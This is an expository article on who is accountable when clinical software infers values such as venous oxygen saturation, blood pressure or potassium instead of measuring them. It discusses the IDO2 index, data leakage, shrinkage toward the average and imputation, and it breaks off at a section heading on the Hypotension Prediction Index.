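# Accountability for acting on clinical values that software infers instead of measuring

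## What an inferred clinical value is and who handles it

An inferred clinical value is a physiological quantity that software estimates from other data instead of measuring it by an accepted reference method, such as a blood test or an arterial catheter. Hospital monitors and decision-support programs display such values, and some automatic drug pumps act on them. When a value is wrong and a patient is harmed, the error may trace back to the company that wrote the algorithm, the agency that allowed it on the market, the hospital that installed it or the clinician who relied on it. The question of accountability is which of them must answer for the harm, and in what sense.

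While a child recovers from heart surgery in a cardiac intensive care unit, a screen can show the IDO2 index (for "inadequate delivery of oxygen"), an inferred value that changes every few seconds. The index is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the oxygen saturation of the child's venous blood is below a set level, such as 40%. Software from the Boston company Etiometry computes it from heart rate, blood pressure and other data that the hospital already collects, without a blood draw to measure the saturation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a new version in April 2026. In the indications that FDA cleared, Etiometry warns users not to treat the index as a substitute for blood samples and not to base any decision solely on it. These warnings are in some tension with the product's appeal, which is to give staff some idea of venous saturation when they have no sample.

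### Some intensive care terms

Oxygen saturation is the percentage of hemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in red blood cells, that has oxygen bound to it. Arterial saturation in a healthy person is usually 95% or more. Venous saturation is lower because the tissues have removed some of the oxygen. If it is very low, the heart and lungs are probably not delivering enough oxygen. Teele, Gazit and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of a Novel Noninvasive Risk Analytics Algorithm*, consider venous saturation dangerous below 50% for a child with two working ventricles, the heart's pumping chambers, and at 25–35% for a child with one.

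The best place to sample is the pulmonary artery, where blood returning from the whole body has mixed. Getting a catheter there means threading it through the heart. *Monitoring changes in mixed venous oxygen saturation using photoplethysmography on the sternum*, a proof-of-concept study of a chest sensor, says clinicians seldom use the measurement because the artery is hard to reach and reaching it can cause complications. Sampling from a large vein near the heart is easier but less exact. Either way, results arrive one sample at a time, and a child can get worse between samples.

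Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, in millimeters of mercury. The heart spends longer relaxing than contracting, so the mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. It is roughly the lower number plus a third of the difference, or about 93 for a reading of 120 over 80. Staff commonly try to keep an adult's mean pressure at 65 or above. When it falls, they may give fluid or a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that raises pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Higher pressure does not guarantee more blood flow, which is one reason clinicians also want to know the venous saturation.

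### Measurement, estimate, imputation and prediction

The line between measuring a quantity and estimating it is not sharp, because a computed number can count as a measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), the international body that maintains the vocabulary of measurement science, defines measurement as "experimentally obtaining" at least one value that it is reasonable to assign to a quantity. This presupposes a description of the quantity, a procedure and a calibrated measuring system. But in a 2013 note, the JCGM interpreted "experimentally obtaining" broadly to include models and calculations as well as direct physical comparison. The draft of the next edition, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC released for comment in 2026, keeps the definition. For clinical purposes, a more useful distinction is between an estimate and the reference measurement, the accepted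 direct test against which people judge the estimate.

An estimate is a value for a quantity, computed from other data with a model that relates the two. Imputation fills in a missing value with an estimate based on the values that are present. A prediction concerns a value or event that does not exist yet.

Most monitors compute something, and so real devices form a range:

- A catheter in an artery carries the pressure of the blood to a sensor, and the monitor calculates the mean from the resulting waveform.
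- A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip and converts a ratio of light readings into arterial saturation with a calibration model, whose slope *Proof of concept non-invasive estimation of peripheral venous oxygen saturation* gives as −25 percentage points per unit of the ratio.
- A continuous glucose sensor sits under the skin, where it measures glucose in the fluid between cells, and its software converts the result into an estimate for blood.
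- The IDO2 index can put a probability on low venous saturation with no sensor in the venous blood at all.
- A model that fills in a missing laboratory result, say a lactate level that nobody ordered, works from the patient's other results and from patterns in other patients' records.

Values toward the end of the list depend less on measurement of the quantity itself and more on assumptions about how similar patients usually behave. A single product can also move along the list depending on the data available. Etiometry's software uses a laboratory venous saturation if one has just come in. When data are missing, as Teele and colleagues describe, it calculates from the relationships in its model of the body.

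Clinical papers tend not to distinguish estimation from prediction. Teele and colleagues write of "predicting" low venous saturation, but they averaged the index over the 30 minutes before each blood sample and compared the average with the sample. That tests an inference about something already present but hidden. The index is also used as a forecast. *Validation of the inadequate delivery of oxygen index* (Holman, Baronov and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which a high index predicted cardiac arrest in newborns 120 minutes ahead. The difference matters for accountability because a clinician who doubts an inferred present value can check it within minutes by drawing blood, at least if a suitable catheter is in place. Nobody can check a forecast on the spot, and if staff treat the child and no arrest follows, it is hard to say afterward whether the forecast was wrong or the treatment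 worked.

### The parties, from manufacturer to patient

The manufacturer, Etiometry, knows most about the algorithm. It holds the code and the validation data, and it decides what the index takes in and how the output looks. Under the federal regulation for this type of device, whose text appears in Innolitics' *Etiometry Platform* (2026), a manufacturer must compare the output with an acceptable reference method in patients representative of those it will be used on, and must test the algorithm on data separate from its training data. The label must state the key assumptions in the calculation and the measured performance with confidence intervals. For the 2026 clearance, Etiometry relied on 16,016 data points from 3,281 children and 4,663 from 779 adults. The company cannot know the condition of the particular child in the bed, and it has limited influence over the quality of the data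 that a given hospital supplies.

FDA knows about a product from what the manufacturer submits. It can refuse the product, restrict which patients it is for and require warnings. For example, it widened the patient group for the IDO2 index in stages. Etiometry (2016) announced the first clearance, for newborns, in October 2016, and Etiometry (2017) announced an extension to children up to 12 in June 2017. Clearance for adults came later. FDA classes the index as adjunctive, meaning that clinicians should use it alongside other vital signs and patient information and not base treatment on it alone. The agency does not observe bedside care, so it depends on adverse event reports to learn what happens there.

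The hospital, or deployer, controls the conditions under which the algorithm runs, and nobody else in the chain is well placed to know them. *Performance of a Risk Analytic Tool* (Abbas, Hussain and colleagues, 2022) describes how a four-bed pediatric cardiac unit in Karachi set one up. Staff connected the bedside monitors and the laboratory feed in November 2018 and the ventilators later. They trained nurses to label blood samples properly so that the algorithm would receive accurate data, and they ran spot checks and audits, which Etiometry verified. Permanent displays went up in October 2019. Doctors did not have to use them and had no agreed reading at which to act. Abbas and colleagues say they do not know what the threshold should be.

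The clinician knows the patient and controls the treatment, including whether to draw blood, but mostly can't see how the algorithm works, and a reading is harder to interpret than it looks. Taken literally, an index above 75 means a greater than 75% chance that venous saturation is low. In Karachi, only 8 of the 19 blood samples taken after such readings showed a saturation below 40%. Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that proportion, 66.5%, is below 75%, although the estimate is shaky because the samples came from only nine patients. Loomba, Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *The inadequate oxygen delivery index and its correlation with venous saturation*, checked the index in 15 children against blood from the large vein below the heart, using a cut-off of 24.5. Saturation was under 50% for only 44% of readings above the cut-off, while readings below it correctly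 ruled this out 91% of the time. In this small sample, low readings seem more trustworthy than high ones.

A low index can lead clinicians to forgo a direct measurement. Holman and colleagues, who include an Etiometry employee, illustrate the adult version with a patient whose index began to rise nine hours into an episode of instability after bypass surgery. Staff took a central venous sample, which recalibrated the algorithm, and the index settled at a low value. This reassured them, and they did not insert a pulmonary artery catheter. That may well have spared the patient a needless risk, but forgoing the catheter also removes the instrument that would have exposed a wrong estimate, so falsely reassuring estimates are less likely to be discovered.

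Patients, or the parents of a small child, usually cannot tell which numbers on a screen come from a blood test and which come from a model. They can consent to or refuse treatment in general terms, but they have no practical control over an inferred value, and the patient is the one injured if it is wrong.

### Decision support and closed-loop control

The importance of the clinician's role depends on what the software connects to. Decision support gives clinicians information or recommendations and leaves the action to them. Etiometry's software displays the IDO2 index in this way. Under its FDA clearance, the display module is not for controlling bedside devices or sounding alarms. A wrong reading affects the patient only if someone acts, or fails to act, because of it.

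A closed-loop device adjusts a treatment automatically, using feedback from a physiological sensor. For example, a pump might deliver a vasopressor to keep mean arterial pressure at 65. If the sensor reads 58, the controller raises the dose, then eases off as the pressure climbs. Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, points out in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* that the patient becomes part of the control system and the clinician does less to respond to changes, which creates new types of risk. If the sensor reads 58 when the true pressure is 75, the pump gives more drug to a patient who does not need it, and may do so for some time before anyone checks. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives recommendations specific to these devices on design, testing and labeling.

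### Five senses of accountability

If the index reads low, the team puts off a blood sample and the child's heart stops, the question of who is accountable combines several questions. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of responsibility: causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. In medicine it helps to divide role-responsibility into professional and regulatory duties, because different bodies impose and enforce them.

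Causal accountability means having been a cause of the harm, not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a standard test, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The low reading, the postponed sample, or a mislabeled tube of blood that gave the algorithm wrong data hours earlier could each pass this test. Software can therefore be a cause, and its designers can also give it tasks. But in their view it cannot have legal or moral duties, be liable or be morally responsible, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise.

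A person or institution is morally accountable only if they were a cause of the outcome, had a real choice, and could have foreseen the consequences. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others could expect of them. A physician might be a cause of the arrest and still not deserve blame for it if they had no reason to doubt the reading.

Professional accountability concerns the duties of a clinical role, for which a nurse or physician answers to an employer or a licensing board. Porter and colleagues propose that a role duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Etiometry's warning against deciding solely on the index amounts to a duty to check it, and by these criteria that check should be achievable. A physician can check the index when a catheter is in place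 and the laboratory is quick, but may not be able to while covering many beds at night, and the hospital decides staffing levels.

Regulatory accountability covers the duties that public law places on an organization whether or not anyone is harmed. Etiometry must validate the index, label it truthfully and report adverse events, and it answers to the FDA if it fails to. European law also places duties on deployers of some AI systems.

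Legal liability arises only after harm, and it leads to compensation or punishment. In negligence, the most common route in common-law countries, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused harm of a kind that the duty covers. A manufacturer may also face strict liability for a defective product, and an employer may be liable for the wrongs of its staff. A wrong value on a screen therefore does not by itself make anyone liable. Porter and colleagues worry that in practice the clinician will bear the liability anyway, as a "liability sink", because the last person in the chain is often the easiest to sue.

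## How software estimates a value nobody measured

Each way of estimating an unmeasured value fails in different circumstances, so a clinician's chance of catching a wrong reading depends partly on how the software produced it. Some products use a neural network trained on paired recordings of an easily obtained signal and the quantity of interest. The IDO2 index instead combines incoming data with a mathematical model of the body. Programs that work from patient records often have to fill gaps first with statistical estimates of results that nobody obtained.

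### Networks trained on paired recordings

The clip that reads oxygen saturation from a patient's finger also produces a waveform. Light passing through the finger dims slightly with each heartbeat as blood fills the vessels, and the record of this dimming is the photoplethysmogram, or PPG. It contains no pressure reading. Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG*, explain why it may still carry information about pressure. An artery behaves roughly like an elastic tube, along which a pulse travels at a speed of

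√(E·h / 2·r·d)

where E is the stiffness of the wall, h its thickness, r the radius of the artery and d the density of the blood. Higher pressure makes the artery less able to stretch, so the pulse reaches the finger sooner. Unfortunately age and disease stiffen arteries as well. Cold, a tight sensor or a drug that narrows the vessels can also change the waveform while the pressure stays the same.

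Engineers train a neural network to estimate blood pressure from a finger sensor's signal. They collect recordings from patients who have both a finger sensor and an arterial catheter, cut them into windows of perhaps ten seconds, and label each window with the pressure from the catheter. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average squared difference between its output and the label. PulseDB, a public collection that many groups use, holds more than 5.2 million such windows from 5,361 patients in intensive care or surgery. The trained network takes a new window and returns a systolic and a diastolic pressure, the upper and lower numbers of a blood pressure reading. It does this for any input in the right format, including one from a sensor that has slipped, unless separate software rejects the signal first.

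Accuracy is still modest in most careful tests. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) and ISO standard for cuff devices allows a mean error of about 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of about 8 mmHg. *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods* (2026) compared several leading networks on 101,453 signal windows from 1,103 adults, and none met these limits. Adding demographic data to one network cut its error by 23%, to an average of 4.75 mmHg for systolic pressure. Some of that improved estimate comes from what is usual for people like the patient rather than from the patient's own signal.

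Software can also estimate potassium from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Potassium affects the electrical behavior of heart muscle, so an abnormal level can alter the ECG, and engineers have trained networks on ECGs paired with blood tests. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Potassium Abnormality Detection and Estimation* (Kaur, Gill and colleagues, 2026) covers 33 studies and reports average errors of roughly 0.26 to 0.53 mmol/L among those that estimated a concentration. Doctors treat a level of 6.5 mmol/L as an emergency whatever the ECG looks like, and a level of 6.0 if the ECG has changed, so an error of 0.5 can decide whether a patient gets urgent treatment. Kaur and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be low in only four of the studies, and most of the others were reported too incompletely to tell.

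The only randomized trial in the review tested an alert for high potassium, not a displayed number. The alert caught about half of the cases, and the overall treatment rate hardly differed between the two arms (8.0% and 7.7%). But among patients whom it correctly flagged, the share treated within three hours rose from 41.6% to 69.1%, without clinicians having to trust an exact value.

A network of this kind can also respond to something other than potassium. *Monitoring serum potassium concentration in patients with severe hyperkalemia* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) followed 76 emergency patients in Taipei through treatment for dangerously high potassium. In three of them, the ECG estimate stayed high after the blood level had returned to normal. All three had acute heart disease, and their estimates returned to normal within two weeks as it subsided. The network had detected a real heart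 abnormality, but a doctor who relied on its estimate would have kept treating the patient to lower a potassium level that was already normal.

### When the same patient is in the training and test data

Published error figures depend heavily on how researchers divide their data. A test should measure how well the software works on new patients, so no patient in the test set should also be in the training set. Many studies instead pool the waveform windows from all patients and split them at random, which puts windows from the same patient in both sets. The network can then score well by matching personal features of a patient's waveform, such as the shape their arteries give it, to a pressure from that patient's training data. This data leakage makes the error look smaller than it will be in use.

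PPG2ABP, a well-known network from 2022, reconstructs a whole arterial pressure waveform from the light signal. Its developers reported a systolic error of 5.73 mmHg. According to Potail and colleagues, a later inspection of the source code showed that overlapping ten-second windows had been split at random, so the same patients appeared in training and testing. They also describe a benchmark by González and colleagues in which most models, when tested on new patients, did only modestly better than always predicting the training average, and some did no better.

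Glucose is a more extreme example. In *Reassessing the Feasibility of PPG-Based Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Level Estimation*, Ramesh, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods for estimating blood glucose from the light signal and ran them on data from 4,626 surgical patients. They scored each method with R², the share of the variation in true glucose that the estimates account for. A perfect method scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The best network scored 0.60 under a random split. On patients it had not seen, it scored −0.04, slightly worse than guessing the average, and its average error rose from 14 to 26 mg/dL.

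Ramesh and colleagues applied each laboratory glucose result to a 16-minute stretch of signal, and every short window cut from that stretch carried the same label. After a random split, a test window could therefore come from the same recording as training windows with an identical answer. They also gave the network an earlier session from the same patient and tested it on a later one. The score was again about zero (−0.08), although only 76 patients had two sessions and the result varied a good deal. The network seems to have relied mostly on the recording and hardly on the patient's lasting characteristics.

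The usual clinical score for glucose meters did not reveal the failure. The Clarke error grid sorts readings by the harm they might lead to, and its two best zones count as clinically acceptable. On unseen patients, about 97% of the network's estimates fell in those zones, but so did about 97% of the constant guesses, because most patients have a glucose near the average. A manufacturer could truthfully quote the 97% for a product that always reports the same value. None of the original papers came with code, so Ramesh and colleagues rebuilt the methods from written descriptions, and their versions may be somewhat worse than the originals. But that difference could hardly explain why the same network did so well under one split and failed under another.

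The loss of accuracy is smaller for blood pressure. Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025), in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, trained five networks on PulseDB. The best had an average systolic error of 9.0 mmHg when the test patients had also supplied training data and 13.9 mmHg when they had not. On data from other sources, the error ranged from 10.0 to 18.6 mmHg. They call the use of the same patients in training and testing calibration, not leakage, which is fair if a hospital will collect catheter readings from each patient and adapt the network to them. The 9.0 mmHg figure does not apply to a patient who has never had a catheter.

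This matters for accountability because a buyer cannot tell from an error figure how the developer split the data. The federal rule for the type of device that includes the IDO2 index requires test data separate from the training data. A random split of windows could arguably meet that wording, though an FDA reviewer may well ask for more.

Testing a model on patients it was not trained on may still not show how well it works without a measured starting value. Lee, Sujanyal and colleagues (2026), in *Blood Pressure Estimation for Hemodynamic Monitoring Using Reduced Photoplethysmography Features*, recorded 141 intensive care patients at the Mayo Clinic in Florida for ten minutes each and kept the 100 with good signals. They trained a model on 80 patients and tested it on the other 20. Its average error for mean arterial pressure was 3.5 mmHg, and it detected all four episodes of low pressure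 in the test group with one false alarm. But the software first compared its estimate with a reading from the patient's arterial catheter and corrected every later estimate by the difference. Many patients' pressure will change little in ten minutes, so repeating the first catheter reading might be nearly as accurate. The result is encouraging for short-term tracking in patients who have a catheter or another trustworthy reading to start from, but it is little evidence of how the software would perform without such a reading or ten hours after it.

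### Why extreme patients look closer to average

Even a well-trained network with no leakage errs in a predictable direction. Training it to minimize average squared error pulls its estimates toward the middle of the population, an effect statisticians call shrinkage, and the patients furthest from the middle are usually the ones in danger.

Let Y be the true mean arterial pressure, which varies among patients with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let X be the signal, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. If X and Y are jointly normal, the best estimate is a straight line, μ + bX, and least squares chooses the slope b that makes the average of (Y − μ − bX)² smallest. That average works out as σ² − 2bρσ + b², which is lowest at b = ρσ. The estimate is therefore

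Ŷ = μ + ρσX

Now consider only the patients whose true pressure is some value y. Their signals differ, but on average X equals ρ(y − μ)/σ. Putting this into the estimate gives

E[Ŷ | Y = y] = μ + ρ²(y − μ)

When a patient's pressure is extreme, the imperfect correlation between signal and pressure moves the estimate toward the average twice. The signal is, on average, less extreme than the pressure, and the fitted line then gives an estimate less extreme than the signal because the signal is unreliable.

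Suppose the average pressure is 80 mmHg, the correlation is 0.7 and a patient's true pressure is 55. The expected estimate is 80 + 0.49 × (55 − 80), or about 68. The usual alarm limit is 65, so the typical estimate for this patient would not set off the alarm even though the pressure is dangerously low. The average estimate falls to 65 only when the true pressure is about 49. Individual estimates vary around these averages. If the population standard deviation is 15, a single estimate for a patient at 55 has roughly a 36% chance of falling below 65.

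However, the average true pressure among all patients whose screen reads 68 is 68, so in that sense the estimate is correct. A manufacturer could truthfully report that its estimates have no systematic error at any displayed value, even if they average about 13 mmHg too high for patients whose true pressure is 55. Both statements can be true because the first averages over patients with the same displayed value and the second over patients with the same true pressure.

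Developers can undo the shrinkage by stretching the estimates away from the mean, but this also magnifies the noise. In the example, the typical (root-mean-square) error would rise from 10.7 to 15.3 mmHg, slightly worse than the 15 mmHg error from estimating 80 for every patient. A better remedy is a signal with a higher correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected estimate for the patient whose true value is 55 would be about 60.

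The pattern appears in practice, even though real networks are not straight lines and real pressures are not exactly normal. When Ramesh and colleagues plotted estimated against true glucose, the points formed a flat band near the average instead of the diagonal an accurate method would produce. Tae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Change Point-Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation*, tested four networks on whole recordings and on unstable intervals alone. Average systolic error was about 14 to 15 mmHg overall and 16 to 18 in the unstable intervals. They attribute the increase to rapid changes in pressure. However, they counted an interval as unstable if its mean pressure was below 65 or its systolic pressure above 180, which selects for extreme levels at least as much as for change. The error from guessing the same value every time also rose, from 16.5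 to 21.1, as one would expect if distance from the average explains much of the increase.

The potassium study is harder to interpret. In 18 patients whom Chen and colleagues tested shortly after dialysis, the average laboratory value had fallen from 7.3 to 4.1 mmol/L, while the average ECG estimate had fallen only from 6.6 to 5.0. The low estimate before dialysis is consistent with shrinkage toward typical values, although the software also could not report anything above 7.5. The high estimate afterward fits less well, because 4.1 is a typical potassium value and an estimate pulled toward typical values should have been close to it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the heart's electrical activity recovers more slowly than blood potassium, which seems a more plausible explanation for the high estimate. The study also included only patients whose first ECG estimate was at least 5.5, so the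 gap before treatment may be larger in patients generally.

Calibrating to the individual helps because it replaces the population's average with the patient's own starting point, but the estimate becomes less accurate when the patient's pressure moves away from that point. Tae and colleagues tested a network that received a fresh reference pressure every two hours, and its systolic error was 9.3 mmHg. Extra readings when the pressure shifted reduced the error to 5.8 mmHg, while the same number at random moments reduced it only to 7.4. Finding those shifts required the true pressure, but when software had to detect them from the light signal, the error was 7.3. In the surgical data, 85% of the unstable windows came while patients were receiving a vasopressor. The drug can change the light signal itself, so the estimate is least reliable while staff are adjusting the treatment that depends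 on it.

### Bayesian estimation with a model of the body

The IDO2 index is calculated differently, starting from physiology. The Fick principle is the textbook relation between blood flow and venous saturation. If an adult's heart pumps 5 liters of blood a minute, each liter contains 150 grams of hemoglobin, and each gram can carry about 1.34 milliliters of oxygen, then the blood can carry roughly 1,000 milliliters of oxygen a minute. If the tissues use 250 of those, saturation drops by about 25 percentage points, from perhaps 98% in the arteries to 73% in the veins. If the heart's output halves and the tissues use as much oxygen as before, venous saturation falls to about 48%.

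Monitors do not usually show the heart's output or the tissues' oxygen use, so software has to treat them as hidden quantities. A Bayesian estimator holds a probability distribution over their possible values and repeats two steps. It first moves the distribution forward in time, using the model's equations for how quickly such quantities can change. When a new heart rate, blood pressure or laboratory result arrives, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each possible state by the probability of seeing that result in that state, then rescaling so that the total is 1. States in which the result was unlikely become less probable. To obtain the IDO2 index, the software adds up the probability of all states in which venous saturation is below the chosen threshold. Holman and colleagues note that it can do this every five seconds in adult intensive care.

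A Bayesian index can run on its physiological model alone, so it keeps working when data are missing. It can then mislead clinicians by showing a plausible number that depends less and less on data from the patient. A blood pressure monitor that loses its sensor, by contrast, shows a blank or an obviously false trace, and someone comes to fix it.

In a well-built estimator, the distribution widens as the data age, but a single probability does not show how wide it is. Suppose the best estimate of one child's venous saturation is 45%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the distribution is normal, the probability that the true value is below 40% is about 11%. If another child's best estimate is 60%, with a standard deviation of 16 points because little information has arrived, the probability is also about 11%. The index is the same for both children, although the first is close to the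 danger level and the second mainly needs a new measurement.

Shrinkage affects this method too. If an observation equals the true value plus random noise, and all the distributions are normal, Bayes' rule produces an estimate partway between the observation and the model's prior prediction. For a patient whose true value is y, the average estimate is again μ + ρ²(y − μ), where μ is now the prior prediction for that patient and ρ is the correlation between observation and truth. Sparse or noisy data lower ρ, which keeps the estimate closer to μ. The model's equations may also not fit the patient. Holman and colleagues excluded adults on mechanical circulatory support, machines that do part of the heart's pumping, and a model of an unassisted circulation could hardly be relied on for them.

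### How well the IDO2 index detects low saturation

Teele and colleagues tested the index on 20,424 blood samples taken from 3,018 children at five hospitals between 2016 and 2018, a different period from the one the developers had used to build the index. To see how much the index depends on plentiful data, they calculated it three times. The first version used all the available data. The second left out earlier laboratory measurements of venous saturation. The third also reduced the monitor signals to one reading of blood pressure and arterial saturation every ten minutes and one of heart rate every minute.

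Their measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that the index is higher before a randomly chosen low sample than before a randomly chosen one that was not low. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect index would score 1.

| Saturation threshold | All data | No earlier venous saturations | Sparse signals as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
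| Below 40% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Below 50% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

At the 40% threshold, the AUC falls from 0.89 to 0.83 without earlier venous samples, so part of the index's accuracy comes from recent measurements of the value it is supposed to estimate. An estimate would be most useful for a child with no suitable catheter, who has no such measurements. For that child, the relevant AUC is 0.83, or 0.78 if the signals are poor. These scores are still respectable, and they show that the model extracts real information from ordinary monitoring.

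A high reading is less reliable than the AUC suggests, because low saturation (below 40%) was rare, occurring in 1,168 samples, or 5.7%. Teele and colleagues give no sensitivity (the share of low samples that would trigger an alert) or specificity (the share of other samples that would not). Suppose that a hospital picked an alert level at which both were 80%, which is about what an AUC of 0.89 allows if the index has bell-shaped distributions of equal width in the two groups. The alert would catch 934 of the 1,168 low samples, but it would also go off for 3,851 of the other 19,256. Of the 4,785 alerts in total, 19.5% would be correct.

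The proportion of alerts that are correct depends on the patients as much as on the algorithm. Among children over one year old, only 3% of samples were below 40%, so the same assumed accuracy would make about one alert in nine correct. With the sparse data, where sensitivity and specificity might each be about 71%, one in eight alerts would be correct across all ages. At the 50% threshold, 17.6% of samples were low, so nearly half of alerts would be correct. The absence of an alert is much more informative. In the main example, 98.5% of the samples without one would be at or above 40%.

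Potassium estimates show the same imbalance in practice. Kaur and colleagues cite a study in which only 1.4% of positive results were correct, while 99.9% of negative results were. In another, 13.2% of positive results were correct among intensive care patients and 29% among those with advanced kidney disease, who have high potassium more often.

With odds like these, an alert justifies looking at the child and perhaps drawing blood, but not starting a drug. Etiometry itself describes IDO2 as an "adjunctive prioritization index" that may draw attention to changes in risk. Even as a way to set priorities, it is limited at the top of its range. With the 30% threshold and no earlier venous samples, Teele and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between readings in the highest quarter and those in the quarter below. They had few samples with saturations that low, so a difference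 may exist, but their result doesn't support treating a reading of 90 as more alarming than one of 70.

The blood tests have errors of their own. Teele and colleagues did not know exactly where each catheter's tip lay, and staff may have mislabeled some samples. Such errors probably made the index look a little worse than it is.

### Filling gaps in a patient's record

Many decision-support programs expect a fixed list of inputs, say forty vital signs and laboratory results, and no patient has had all forty measured in the past hour, so the programs impute the missing ones. The simplest method is mean imputation, which fills every gap with the average of the available results. Lactate, for example, is an acid that builds up when tissues lack oxygen, and doctors often regard a level above 2 mmol/L as raised. If the average in a hospital is 1.8 mmol/L, the program assigns 1.8 to every patient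 without a lactate test, however ill they are. This is the most extreme form of shrinkage, with ρ equal to zero.

Regression imputation estimates a missing value from the patient's other results. The developer fits an equation that predicts lactate from, for example, blood pressure, acidity and heart rate, and the program fills the gap with the equation's output. The estimate now depends on the patient, but the formula in the previous calculation still applies, and a patient with very high lactate will on average receive a more moderate value. Imputed values also vary less than measured ones because they all lie exactly on the fitted line. A second algorithm that takes them as inputs cannot distinguish them from measurements, so it treats them as more reliable than they are.

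The statistician Donald Rubin developed multiple imputation to deal with this overconfidence. Instead of one value, the program draws several from the range that the other data make plausible, runs the analysis on each completed record and combines the answers. For m completed records, the variance of the combined result is

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

where W is the average variance within each analysis and B is the variance between their answers. The second term represents the uncertainty that comes from not having the data. Rubin designed the method for surveys and studies, where the aim is an average or a trend for a whole population. Software can borrow the idea for an individual, but a bedside display usually has room for only one number. Suppose five draws for a patient's lactate are 1.4, 1.9, 2.1, 2.8 and 3.3. Their average is 2.3, which looks raised, yet two of the five are below 2. A doctor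 who sees only the 2.3 has lost the most useful thing the method produced.

A program running in real time at two o'clock cannot use a result from four o'clock, but a researcher with the complete record can, perhaps without noticing. Lee and colleagues had catheter pressures every 30 seconds and wanted one every 15, so they drew a straight line between neighboring readings. This is harmless for making reference values over so short a gap, but it could not run live because it needs the later reading. Using the same procedure across a six-hour gap between blood tests would give the software later results during evaluation and make it look better than it can be at the bedside.

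Live systems commonly carry the last result forward until a new one arrives. That works while the patient is stable. If a child bleeds heavily an hour after a hemoglobin test, the program will keep using the earlier hemoglobin, and any oxygen delivery it calculates from that value will be too high. The safest display would show how old each input is. A model that lets uncertainty grow with time, as a Bayesian estimator can, is better than a fixed value if the screen shows the uncertainty.

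### When the absence of a test is informative

All these methods have to assume something about why a value is missing. If a tube broke in the laboratory, the gap has nothing to do with the patient, and the available results are a fair guide to the missing one. If staff test older patients more often, the gap depends on age, but age is in the record and the software can adjust for it. Standard multiple imputation relies on something like this second case. Often, though, a doctor orders a lactate test because a patient looks gray and clammy, which nobody has typed into the record. Then the gap depends on what the doctor saw, which the software can't access.

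In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 100 have high lactate. Doctors spot most of them, testing 80 of the 100, along with 180 of the other 900. Of the 260 tested patients, 31% have high lactate. Of the 740 untested patients, 20 do, or 2.7%. Software that learned the rate from the tested patients and applied it to the untested would overstate their risk more than tenfold, because it would ignore the evidence that a patient whose doctor ordered no test was probably well.

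Developers can use this evidence by adding a missingness indicator, an extra input that is 1 if the result is absent and 0 if it is present. The algorithm can then give untested patients a lower risk. This often improves predictions, but the algorithm has partly learned the habits of the doctors at one hospital at one time. If the hospital begins to test everyone on admission, having a result no longer suggests higher risk. If the laboratory's computer link fails, results for very sick patients go missing, and the algorithm treats them like patients nobody was worried about. The code is unchanged in both cases, and the manufacturer may not know that anything has happened. The hospital knows or could find out, which is a reason to give it some responsibility for rechecking an algorithm after changing its testing policy.

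The validation of the IDO2 index has the same difficulty. Teele and colleagues could compare the index with a measured value only when someone had drawn blood from a child with a suitable catheter. The five hospitals took between 4.0 and 9.4 samples per child. The results exclude children without such a catheter and hours when nobody thought a sample necessary. The index may work just as well in those cases, but the study did not test it there.

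Using the index can make this worse. Low readings can lead staff to forgo direct measurements, so the algorithm helps determine who is tested. Anyone who later evaluates or retrains it on the hospital's records will find few of the cases it missed.

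## Testing an inferred index: the Hypotension Prediction Index

Researchers can check the IDO2 index only against blood samples that someone chose to take. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a score that warns anesthesiologists of low blood pressure (hypotension) during surgery, is easier to check because the monitor records within minutes whether the pressure fell. Several teams have also tested it in randomized trials. The results allow researchers to assess separately whether the index is accurate, whether using it reduces hypotension, and whether that reduction improves patients' outcomes.

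Edwards Lifesciences, a California company, developed the index for its HemoSphere monitor. The software takes the pressure waveform from an arterial catheter or a finger cuff and extracts 23 features from it. Feras Hatib of Edwards and colleagues, who published the index in 2018, chose these from 3,022 single features and about 2.6 million combinations. The model is a logistic regression, which in general has the form

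score = 100 / (1 + e^−z), with z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₃x₂₃

where the x's are the features and the b's are weights fitted in training. Edwards keeps the details secret. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means that mean arterial pressure is more likely to drop below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. An alarm sounds at 85. According to Edwards Lifesciences' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software*, the score updates every 20 seconds, and a pop-up window tells staff to review the patient if it stays high for two updates in a row or reaches 100.

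The index forecasts hypotension rather than inferring the present pressure, which the monitor already shows. But developers of forecasts and of inferred values must both choose which examples to train and test on, what to count as the right answer, and what simpler method to compare the software with. As with forecasts of cardiac arrest, successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

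### How the choice of data inflated the accuracy

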